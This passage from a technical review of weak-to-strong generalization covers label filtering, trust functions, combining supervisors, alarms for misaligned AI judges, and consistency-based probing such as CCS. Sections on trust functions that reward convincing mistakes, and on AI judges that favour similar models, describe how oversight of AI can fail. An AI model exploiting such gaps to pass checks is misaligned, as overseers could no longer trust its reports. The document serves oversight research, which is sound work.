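| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

This student cannot represent how the supervisor's behaviour differs between typical and atypical examples, so it learns the supervisor's average behaviour over the student's training data. The supervisor is most accurate on the mix of typical and atypical examples it was trained on, and the student does best when it is trained on that mix too. In the second row, the student ends up worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels would not help.

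The last two rows are surprising because balancing the student's data makes the result worse. Liu and colleagues found the same effect with real images. They trained classifiers on top of frozen vision models, using four datasets with misleading cues, such as a background that can suggest the wrong kind of bird. When the supervisor was trained on skewed data, students gained on all four datasets if their own data were equally skewed, but gained less as the share of atypical examples in their data rose to one half. Balancing the student's data helped only when the supervisor's data had also been balanced.

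Liu and colleagues also tried a remedy, which was to retrain the student on the examples where it was most confident. They used a loss that penalises firm disagreement with a weak label less than cross-entropy does:

loss = (1 − v^k) / k

Here v is the student's probability for the weak label. The loss approaches cross-entropy as k approaches 0, while at k = 1 it never exceeds 1. Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data and the student's data were balanced, choosing confident examples mattered more than changing the loss. Removing the selection lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while switching to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0 points. The confident subset contained fewer atypical examples, so the remedy worked partly by dropping the images the supervisor was worst at labelling.

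### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

A supervisor may also have to label data unlike anything it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested this with AlexNet as the supervisor and a DINO model as the student, a setup much like the 2023 image test. In one test, the supervisor was trained on ordinary photographs and then labeled photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor.

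Three further datasets came with natural shifts. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an unshifted case for comparison.

| Images | What changed | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Chaining | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| Wild animals | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 70.8 | 97.9 |
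| Satellite images | Time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 | 59.7 |

On the satellite images, all three methods left the student slightly worse than its supervisor. The confidence loss did worst, as one would expect, because it strengthens the student's answers whether or not they are right. The student could have learned the task, since its ceiling was more than twice the supervisor's accuracy.

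These experiments did not hold the error rate fixed, so some of the damage may come from the number of errors rather than their pattern. The effect was milder for text. With naive finetuning, students beat their supervisors in all five shifted text classification tests, though in one case the margin was only 26.0% to 25.7%.

Using several supervisors improved accuracy. Under a shift, models that differed only in their random starting point varied much more in accuracy than usual. In a method called RAVEN, the student learns how much weight to give each supervisor, starting with examples on which they all agree. Average accuracy on the three shifted image datasets was 46.8% with one supervisor, 49.7% with three equally weighted ones, and about 52% with RAVEN. Combining supervisors can cancel mistakes that differ between them but not mistakes they all make.

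The weights that make the supervisors' combined labels most accurate are not necessarily the best for training the student. Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error with these weights can be arbitrarily many times its avoidable error with the best weights, because the weights are chosen without considering which errors the student filters out.

### Similarity between the two models' mistakes

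Some mistakes are ones that the student would have made anyway. Goel and colleagues, who found larger gains when the two models were less similar, measured similarity as agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities, but definite answers are enough for an example with two options. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions and the untrained student on 75%. They would both be right on 60% and both wrong on 5%, so chance agreement is 65%.

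| Share of all questions | Models agree on 65% | Models agree on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5% | 15% |
| Only the student right | 15% | 5% |
| Only the supervisor right | 20% | 10% |
| Similarity | 0 | 0.57 |

The less similar student already has the right answer to three quarters of the questions its supervisor gets wrong, compared with a quarter for the more similar student. Measuring similarity this way requires true labels because the chance level depends on both models' accuracies.

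Goel and colleagues found only a correlation between greater similarity and smaller gains. Showing that similarity reduces the gain would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. Liu and colleagues could vary similarity directly in their linear model, and the gain grew as similarity fell. With language models, choosing a different design may not reduce similarity enough, because Goel and colleagues saw signs that even models with quite different architectures make similar mistakes.

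### Features more prominent than the truth

A student can also make mistakes that it did not learn from weak labels. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that get answers from a pretrained model using either no labels or only labels for a much easier task. They showed Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and gave one of them, chosen at random, a conspicuous feature. Depending on the version, the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with the solution, extra punctuation, or a different tense. The methods became less accurate, especially when the added feature was prominent to the model.

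The experiments also used political statements that could be sorted either by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method was reliable across the tests.

The confidence loss relies on the same kind of unsupervised answer as these experiments, although they did not involve weak-to-strong training. If a student's own answers follow political leaning or a speaker's apparent opinion, strengthening those answers would make the student contradict correct labels.

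Experiments with constructed errors suggest that a student tends to correct mistakes it cannot predict from the input, provided that most labels on similar examples are right and it can represent the correct answer. It tends to copy errors that follow a simple rule, and to keep errors it would have made without the supervisor. New mistakes become likely when the student's data differ from what the supervisor can label well, or when the student's own answers depend on something other than the truth.

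## Deciding case by case which labels to trust, with some true labels

A student that is usually right when it contradicts its supervisor can still be wrong about a particular example. Several methods therefore estimate which model to believe on each example. Most of them need true labels for at least some examples.

### Bayes' rule for one disputed label

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The supervisor, which is right on 70% of questions, answers yes. The student gives a probability of 80% to no, and it is well calibrated, so it is right on 80% of the questions where it is this sure. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent, meaning that the supervisor is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the student is right. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the student is right, given that they disagree:

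(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The label should change to no. If the student were only 60% sure, the result would be 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39, and the supervisor's answer should stand. The two answers are equally likely when the student's confidence equals the supervisor's accuracy. The product loss described earlier does the same calculation but uses the supervisor's predicted probability on each example instead of its average accuracy.

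The result depends on both calibration and independence. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails, using 100 questions on which the student is 80% sure.

| Situation | Only the student right | Only the supervisor right | Student's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| The student is right on only 65 of the 100 | 19.5 | 24.5 | 44% |
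| The supervisor is right on 85 of the 100 | 12 | 17 | 41% |
| The models share 12 errors instead of 6 | 18 | 8 | 69% |

The decision reverses if the student is overconfident. It also reverses if the supervisor is more accurate than usual on the questions where the student is confident. That higher accuracy is likely, because questions that are easy for one model tend to be easy for another. In the last row, the extra shared errors leave fewer disputes, and the student is right in more of those that remain. But the models now agree on 12 wrong answers, and no rule for settling disputes can detect these errors.

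Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on questions that both had answered wrongly. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of these questions, and more accurate models had more similar errors, as Goel and colleagues also found. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also found correlated errors in rough numerical estimates. Across 105 pairs of models, the average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family.

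Measuring calibration or dependence usually requires true labels, which show how often the student is right and when both models are wrong. True labels are not needed if one knows how the weak labels relate to the truth. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimated calibration from weak labels on four tabular datasets, and the estimates were useful when the assumed relation was accurate. Methods that use no true labels rely on assumptions of this kind.

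### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

The supervisor's own confidence is the easiest guide to whether a weak label is right. Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisors were generally well calibrated, so the selected labels should have been more accurate than the discarded ones.

Even so, filtering helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. It no longer helped once their accuracy reached 70% to 80%, on both language tasks and chess puzzles. One likely reason is that the filter removes at least 80% of the training data and keeps mostly easy examples. That loss is worth accepting when about 40% of the labels are wrong, but less so when only 20% to 30% are.

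This method uses true labels only to train the supervisor and to check whether the filter works. It also does not take the student into account, although the Bayes calculation depends on both models' confidence.

### Estimating what the student knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the student's own answer as the label whenever a classifier predicted that the student would be right. Their procedure has four steps:

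1. Have the student answer questions from ARC, a set of school science questions with true labels, and mark each answer as right or wrong.
2. Train a classifier, built on the student itself, to predict from a question whether the student will answer it correctly.
3. Apply the classifier to the questions that have only weak labels. Where the predicted probability is above 0.8, replace the weak label with the student's answer.
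4. Elsewhere, keep the weak label but move it slightly towards the labels of similar questions, giving the original label a weight of 0.9.

The student was Qwen-14B, with 14 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy in percent when the supervisor was GPT-2.

| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Naive finetuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
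| Confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Selective method | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Results on BoolQ suggest that deciding case by case can help. The confidence loss, which strengthened the student's answers on every question, left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The selective method improved on the supervisor by 3.7 points, but most of the gap to the ceiling remained.

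The selection was responsible for only part of the gain. Lang, Huang and Li removed parts of the method in turn, using a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B:

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Smoothing towards similar questions only | 89.9 | 82.3 | 81.4 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Selection without smoothing | 90.2 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
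| Full method | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |

In the third row, the student trained on the weak labels while also learning to predict its own success on ARC. This alone made it 0.9 to 1.9 points more accurate than naive finetuning. Using the classifier to choose labels added another 0.25 to 0.85 points. Much of the benefit of the true labels therefore came from training on them and didn't depend on using the classifier to choose labels.

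The cut-off of 0.8 is also a guess about the supervisor's accuracy. If predictions are calibrated and errors are independent, the Bayes rule sets the cut-off at the supervisor's actual accuracy, which is about 0.65 for GPT-2 on SciQ and 0.84 for Qwen-1.8B. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 is therefore too strict for GPT-2 and slightly too lenient for Qwen-1.8B.

### Trust functions

The filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used for chains, called a trust function, predicts the probability that the supervisor's answer is correct. It uses the activations in the supervisor's last layer at the end of the answer. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

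This method reduces the number of wrong labels the student would have to contradict, and leaves the student free to answer the discarded questions in its own way. It doesn't compare the two models' answers.

For their tests of world knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, then used it on the training questions of five other multiple-choice datasets. The table gives the students' average accuracy (%) on those five datasets. The supervisor had 1 billion parameters for the OLMo2 students and 0.6 billion for the Qwen3 student.

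| | OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training | 65.1 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels (naive) | 69.3 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Labels on which two supervisors agree | 70.9 | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 73.7 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 73.8 | 81.2 | 87.0 |

For OLMo2-13B, random weak labels added less than one point to the untrained student's accuracy, while trusted labels added 7.1 points and true labels added 7.4. The filter mattered much less for Qwen3-14B because random weak labels already produced most of the improvement.

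Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this fraction "recovery", and it is not the same as PGR. Recovery starts from the untrained student, whereas PGR starts from the supervisor:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student with true labels − untrained student)

| OLMo2-13B | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.81 |
| Random weak labels | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Trusted labels | 0.96 | 0.99 |

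As in the earlier chess example, PGR can be high even when the weak labels added nothing. The strong ceiling used to calculate PGR here is lower than usual because the student given true labels trained on no more examples than the other students, at most 2,000 per dataset.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also used true labels to set that number. It was the number of questions in each dataset that the supervisor had answered correctly, up to the limit of 2,000. They did not use the correct answers to choose individual labels, but a developer without true labels would have to set the number some other way. None of the methods in the comparison trained the student directly on the 100,000 MMLU labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trust function is a better use of those labels than ordinary training.

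In mathematics, random weak labels worked surprisingly well for Qwen3 students. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 18.9% of the problems in a hard competition before training, 26.0% after training on random weak labels and 26.6% after training on trusted ones. Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the training signal is largely uninformative, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, which is less prone to this. On easier problems, random weak labels lowered its accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%, while trusted labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% it reached with true labels.

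### A chain of trusted labels in chess

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested their chain on chess puzzles. For this test, they trained the trust function on labelled puzzles of the same kind it later scored. The final student had 14 billion parameters.

| Training of the final student | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Random weak labels from the 0.6B supervisor | 38.1% |
| Random weak labels through the chain | 39.1% |
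| True labels | 40.0% |
| Trusted labels from the 0.6B supervisor | 44.1% |
| Trusted labels through the chain | 48.2% |

Chaining added 1 point with random labels and 4.1 points with trusted ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic for chains, where accuracy keeps rising only if each model passes on few new mistakes.

More surprisingly, trusted labels beat true ones, even though about 5% of the trusted labels were wrong according to the dataset. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles that the trust function had selected but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's, the student trained directly from the smallest supervisor fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%. The advantage therefore came mainly from the choice of puzzles rather than from their labels. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, but random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. The small loss from using the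 dataset's moves suggests that some of the supervisor's supposed mistakes were good moves, and a chess engine often rated these supposed mistakes above the dataset's moves.

This makes the result harder to interpret as evidence about correct disagreement. A filter can improve a student by choosing useful examples, even if it recognises wrong labels no better than another filter does.

### Trust functions on other datasets

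A common measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The trust function for the smallest OLMo2 model had very uneven results on the five datasets:

| Dataset | AUC | Labels right among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 100% |
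| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 98% |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 92% |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 76% |

The near-perfect results may reflect overlap in the data. MMLU's large training split collects questions from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used that split, as their figure of 100,000 questions suggests, the trust function had already trained on the right answers to many of the questions it scored. The SciQ and SocialIQA results would then better indicate how it performs on new data.

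The trust function also depends on the format of the task. After training on chess, it had an AUC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing. Lang, Huang and Li found a similar decline with their classifier, which predicts the student's success instead of the supervisor's:

| Questions | AUC when trained on the same dataset | AUC when trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
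| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The classifier performed almost as well when moved from one set of science questions to another, but it did slightly worse than guessing on mathematical word problems. A developer who used its predictions on those problems would replace weak labels with the student's answers on an essentially random selection of questions.

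### Combining several supervisors

Combining supervisors improved accuracy on shifted image data, and it can also help on ordinary questions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, trained five small models on 5,000 true labels from SciQ and used them to supervise a student with 7 billion parameters. Their method treats the supervisors' labels as a small sample of opinions and trains the student to predict both an answer and how much evidence there is for it. All the results below include a form of the confidence loss.

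| Supervision | Student accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor with the highest PGR | 84.1% | 0.71 |
| Three supervisors, simple combination | 83.1% | 0.66 |
| Three supervisors, Bayesian method | 85.0% | 0.76 |
| Five supervisors, simple combination | 85.3% | 0.75 |
| Five supervisors, Bayesian method | 86.6% | 0.83 |

Simply combining three supervisors did worse than using the best of the three alone, so adding supervisors does not always help. For a group of supervisors, PGR here is the average of the PGR values calculated against each one.

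The supervisors make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent. Cui and colleagues found that any two supervisors agreed on about 75% of answers, while two models with about 71% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only 59%. At 75% agreement, both are wrong on about 16% of questions, twice the 8% expected with independent errors. Cui and colleagues took the 75% agreement as a sign that the models complement one another. The supervisors do correct some of one another's errors, but a method that treats them as five independent opinions would overestimate the chance that an answer is right when they agree.

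True labels can help decide how much weight to give each supervisor. For students that learn a linear function, Li and Cai show that the expected loss from choosing the weights imperfectly shrinks in proportion to (m − 1)/n, where m is the number of supervisors and n is the number of true labels. Choosing the weights for a larger student does not require more labels, because the student is already trained and only the supervisors' weights remain unknown.

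With enough true labels, it is better to train the student on them directly. Li and Cai estimate that choosing among weak supervisors loses its advantage at about:

n ≈ noise × (d − k) / R

Here d is roughly the number of separate quantities the student must learn about the task, k is the number of weights to estimate (at most m − 1), and R is the error that remains with the best possible weights. If the noise in the true labels has variance 1, d is 100, k is 4 (for five supervisors), and R is 0.1, the break-even point is about 960 true labels. If better supervisors lowered R to 0.01, it would be about 9,600.

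### Agreement among supervisors and among similar examples

A group of supervisors can agree on a wrong answer, so some methods also check whether they agree on similar examples. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) did this for reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. They wanted to train a model that scores each step of an argument, but had no expert labels for the steps.

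They collected several automatic judgements of each step. A language model assessed it under three different prompts, and three smaller models tried to complete the argument from that point, with the step counting as good if most attempts reached the right final answer. Chan and colleagues then measured how far these judgements agreed on the step itself and, separately, on the 20 most similar steps. This gave four groups:

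| | Judges agree on similar steps | Judges disagree on similar steps |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agree on this step | Most reliable | Agreement may be accidental |
| Judges disagree on this step | Unclear step in a clear area | Least reliable |

They selected 100,000 of 351,000 arguments to balance the four groups. On a type of cell that the scoring model had not trained on, the selected arguments gave an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for the full set. In a separate test, labels from the most reliable group alone, about 62% of all step labels, gave about 64. The result improved further when they added the steps on which the judges disagreed but similar steps were clear.

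These differences are small, so the method mainly saves training data. It also relies on true labels, because the language model was given the correct final answer when judging each step, and completions counted as successful only if they reached that answer. The judging model had 32 billion parameters and the model in training had 4 billion, so this did not test a weak supervisor in the usual sense.

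### How many true labels a trust function needs

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained trust functions on different numbers of labelled chess puzzles and tested each on 1,000 others:

| Labelled puzzles | AUC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

A hundred true labels already give a fairly useful ranking. But a ranking does not show where to draw the line, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe a way to set a cut-off with a small labelled sample from the target task. For a fixed cut-off, let r be the share of wrong labels among the n sample labels that score above it. With 95% confidence, the true share is at most:

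r + √(log(20) / (2n))

If 5% of the checked labels are wrong and the developer wants to keep the true error rate below 10%, n must be about 600. In the example, the chosen cut-off kept 16% of labels, so a random sample would need about 3,700 true labels to include 600 above the cut-off. Choosing the best of many cut-offs requires a further correction.

This guarantee covers only the average, and a random sample can miss a rare kind of question. If one question in a thousand is of that kind, 1,000 random true labels have a 37% chance of including none. Li and Cai prove that such gaps can account for most of the error in choosing supervisors when the rare cases matter a great deal.

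### Reliability estimates on questions nobody can check

Researchers can train a model to estimate how reliable each label is, using questions whose answers people can check, and then apply it to questions that people cannot answer reliably. How well the estimates transfer depends on which features the model learned to use.

A trust function might detect that an answer is correct, or it might instead detect that the question is familiar or that a person would accept the answer. These properties largely coincide on checkable questions, because people can recognise the right answers. They can differ on harder questions, just as the direct translator and the human simulator described earlier give the same reports until someone deceives the camera. On those questions, a trust function that had learned to recognise what people accept would give high scores to convincing mistakes.

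If an estimate learned from science questions also works on common-sense questions, it probably doesn't depend on scientific vocabulary. Transfer across many subjects and from easy questions to hard ones would rule out more dependencies of this kind. But it can't show whether the estimate tracks correctness or another property that accompanies correctness on every question people can check, because the tests all use such questions.

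The failures on new formats also make this a practical concern. The researchers had the right answers to the mathematical word problems, so they could see that the estimates from ARC were useless there. On questions without known answers, the same classifier would still produce probabilities, but researchers couldn't tell from the probabilities alone that they were no longer informative.

If checking answers is possible but expensive, as when an expert needs a week to review a program, a developer can pay to have a random sample checked and measure how reliable the estimate is on the target task. If no one can check any of the answers, a developer who uses the estimate has to assume that its scores are related to correctness in the same way as on checkable questions. Success on checkable questions can support that assumption but can't test it.

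## Telling corrections from mistakes with no true labels

When nobody can check any of the answers, the models' answers alone place no limit on q. On a task with two possible answers, the true labels could match the student on every question where it disagrees with the supervisor, which makes q 1. They could also match the supervisor on all of these questions, which makes q 0, or match each model on some of them, which gives a value in between. The models' answers are the same in every case, so a procedure that uses only those answers must give the same estimate of q.

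A developer can't tell a student's corrections from its mistakes just by collecting more data from the models. The models' probabilities, internal activations and answers to reworded questions would all be the same whichever labels were true. They are evidence only if the developer also assumes something about how they relate to the truth. Burns and colleagues suggest properties that a developer could look for without true labels, such as consistency between a student's answers, but they list reliably estimating a student's error without labels as an open problem.

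### What disagreement alone can prove

When two models disagree on a question, at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement rate, D, therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If they disagree on 20% of questions, at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. A developer who needed both to be 95% accurate would know that at least one fell short, but not which one.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm for AI systems that grade other systems' work. The method checks, for every possible mix of correct answers in the answer key, whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If they could not under any mix, at least one judge must fall short. An earlier version, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), handles yes-or-no judgements, such as whether another model's arithmetic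 is correct.

If the calculation is right, the alarm never gives a false warning, but its silence is only weak evidence that the graders are accurate. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers graded the same 25 pairs of chatbot replies as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. The published counts don't support Corrada-Emmanuel's conclusion that the two graders cannot both have been right at least half the time on each kind of pair. If the panel's grades were all correct, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all 3 ties, so both graders would meet the requirement. The alarm should therefore stay silent, even though both graders failed the requirement when compared with the votes of human experts.

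### Three judges with independent errors

If judges make their errors independently, three of them are enough to estimate everyone's accuracy. Write each answer as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and do the same for the truth. A judge's answer times the truth is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. The average of this product is:

a = 2 · accuracy − 1

Judges with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% therefore have a = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. We can't compute these values directly without the true labels, but we can multiply two judges' answers together, which gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The true label multiplied by itself is always 1, so it cancels out of the product. If the judges' errors are independent, the average product is a₁ · a₂.

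| Judges | Average product (correlation) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 62% |
| 70% and 90% | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 66% |
| 80% and 90% | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 74% |

An observer who sees only these three correlations can work backwards to the first judge:

a₁² = (0.24 × 0.32) / 0.48 = 0.16

This gives a₁ = 0.4, or 70% accuracy, and the same calculation works for the other two judges. Two judges would not be enough, because a correlation of 0.24 could come from accuracies of 70% and 80% or from accuracies of 65% and 90%.

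The calculation needs two further assumptions. The first is that the judges do better than chance on the whole, because accuracies of 30%, 20% and 10% would produce the same three correlations. The second is that each judge is wrong equally often whether the right answer is yes or no. Two judges who always recognise a yes but guess when the answer is no will agree more often than their overall accuracies imply.

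An older method doesn't need symmetry. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often different observers made mistakes in patients' records when the true response was unavailable. Their method starts with a guess at the true responses, uses it to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, replaced this kind of repeated estimation with the three-judge formula. Their judges were noisy sources of training labels, such as simple rules and crowd workers, and their system was on average 170 times faster than earlier ones. It can also handle sources whose errors depend on one another, but someone has to specify or estimate those dependencies.

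### Why a trained student is not an independent judge

A student that learned from the supervisor's labels has copied some of the supervisor's errors, so the two cannot count as independent judges. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student on 80%, and they agree on 80%. Their correlation is 0.6, when independent errors would give 0.24. Add a third judge with 90% accuracy whose errors really are independent of both. The formula now gives:

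| | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 82% |
| Student | 80% | 97% |
| Third judge | 90% | 75% |

When one model copies the other, the formula counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. It therefore overestimates the accuracy of both models and ranks the most accurate judge as the least accurate.

The third judge is still useful, though. If its errors are independent of the student's and of the supervisor's, it should agree more often with whichever of the two is more accurate, however much they have copied from each other. If the judge's accuracy is p, then:

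gain = (agreement with student − agreement with supervisor) / (2p − 1)

In the example, the judge agrees with the student on 74% of questions and with the supervisor on 66%. Dividing the 8-point difference by 0.8 gives the correct gain of 10 points. A developer who didn't know p could still tell that the student had improved, as long as the judge was better than chance.

Such a judge is hard to find among language models, because they tend to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that they also favour answers from models similar to themselves. The researchers had nine models mark other models' written answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the exam and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher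 marks to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

This bias can reverse the conclusion about a student. Suppose a student is right in 25% of its disputes with its supervisor. An independent judge with 90% accuracy would agree with the student in 30% of disputes. If the judge instead repeated 60% of the student's mistakes, while still accepting 90% of its correct answers, it would agree with the student in 67.5% of disputes. Anyone who assumed the judge was independent would then conclude that the student was right in about 72% of disputes.

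### Consistency checks

Right answers have to be consistent with one another, so some tests look for contradictions. A model should give the same answer when someone paraphrases the question. It should not answer yes to both a statement and its negation. If it picks reply A over reply B, it should still pick A when B comes first.

A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong. If a model says yes to both a statement and its negation in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. But a model can pass every check and still often be wrong. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer of two replies will choose the same one when their order is swapped, even if the shorter one is better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes five people who were asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers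 were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were right on the test questions.

To use these checks in a dispute, a developer has to assume that wrong answers are less stable than right ones. Under that assumption, if the supervisor's answer changes when the question is reworded and the student's does not, the student is more likely to be right. The assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but a supervisor that follows a simple wrong rule can be as stable as one that answers correctly.

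### Searching a model's activations for consistent answers

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses consistency to find answers in a model's internal activations, not only to test its outputs. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) start with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" They write each question once with the answer yes and once with the answer no, and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and do the same for the "no" activations, so that the words themselves don't separate the two groups. They then train a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the answer given is correct.

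Let p⁺ be the probability for the yes version and p⁻ the probability for the no version. The loss is:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only when at least one of them is close to 0, so the probe can't minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Computing the loss requires no true labels.

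Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own zero-shot answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. CCS was also less sensitive to misleading prompts. When Burns, Ye and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall.

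Swapping the two sides of the probe leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which side means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues used true labels to choose the more accurate side, though they also describe a method that in principle doesn't need them. In weak-to-strong training, researchers could use the weak labels instead. If the supervisor does better than chance and the probe separates true answers from false ones, the right side is the one that agrees with the weak labels more often.

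### Other features that pass the same test

The argument for CCS was that few features of a question besides its true answer would satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can do so. Let h be 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for the others. The feature could be as irrelevant as having an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of:

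[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This is the lowest possible loss, so a low loss is not evidence that the probe has found the truth. The proof doesn't show that training would find the probe it constructs, because the model may not represent the feature in a way a linear probe can read.

Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that training can find the wrong feature in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. They then used the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to train CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. All three had done well at telling positive reviews from negative ones on the original prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the added words. The two standard methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did CCS in many of its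 50 training runs.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This failure is particularly relevant to weak-to-strong training because the student has learned to predict its supervisor's answers, which can be perfectly consistent even when they are wrong. A consistency search could therefore find the supervisor's opinion in the student's activations instead of the student's own knowledge.

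Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency methods to have the same problem, because a simulated character's beliefs can be as coherent as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a possible fix, which groups similar pairs of activations and normalises each group separately to reduce the influence of distracting features. Canavan and colleagues tried this fix on some of their tests in 2026 and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

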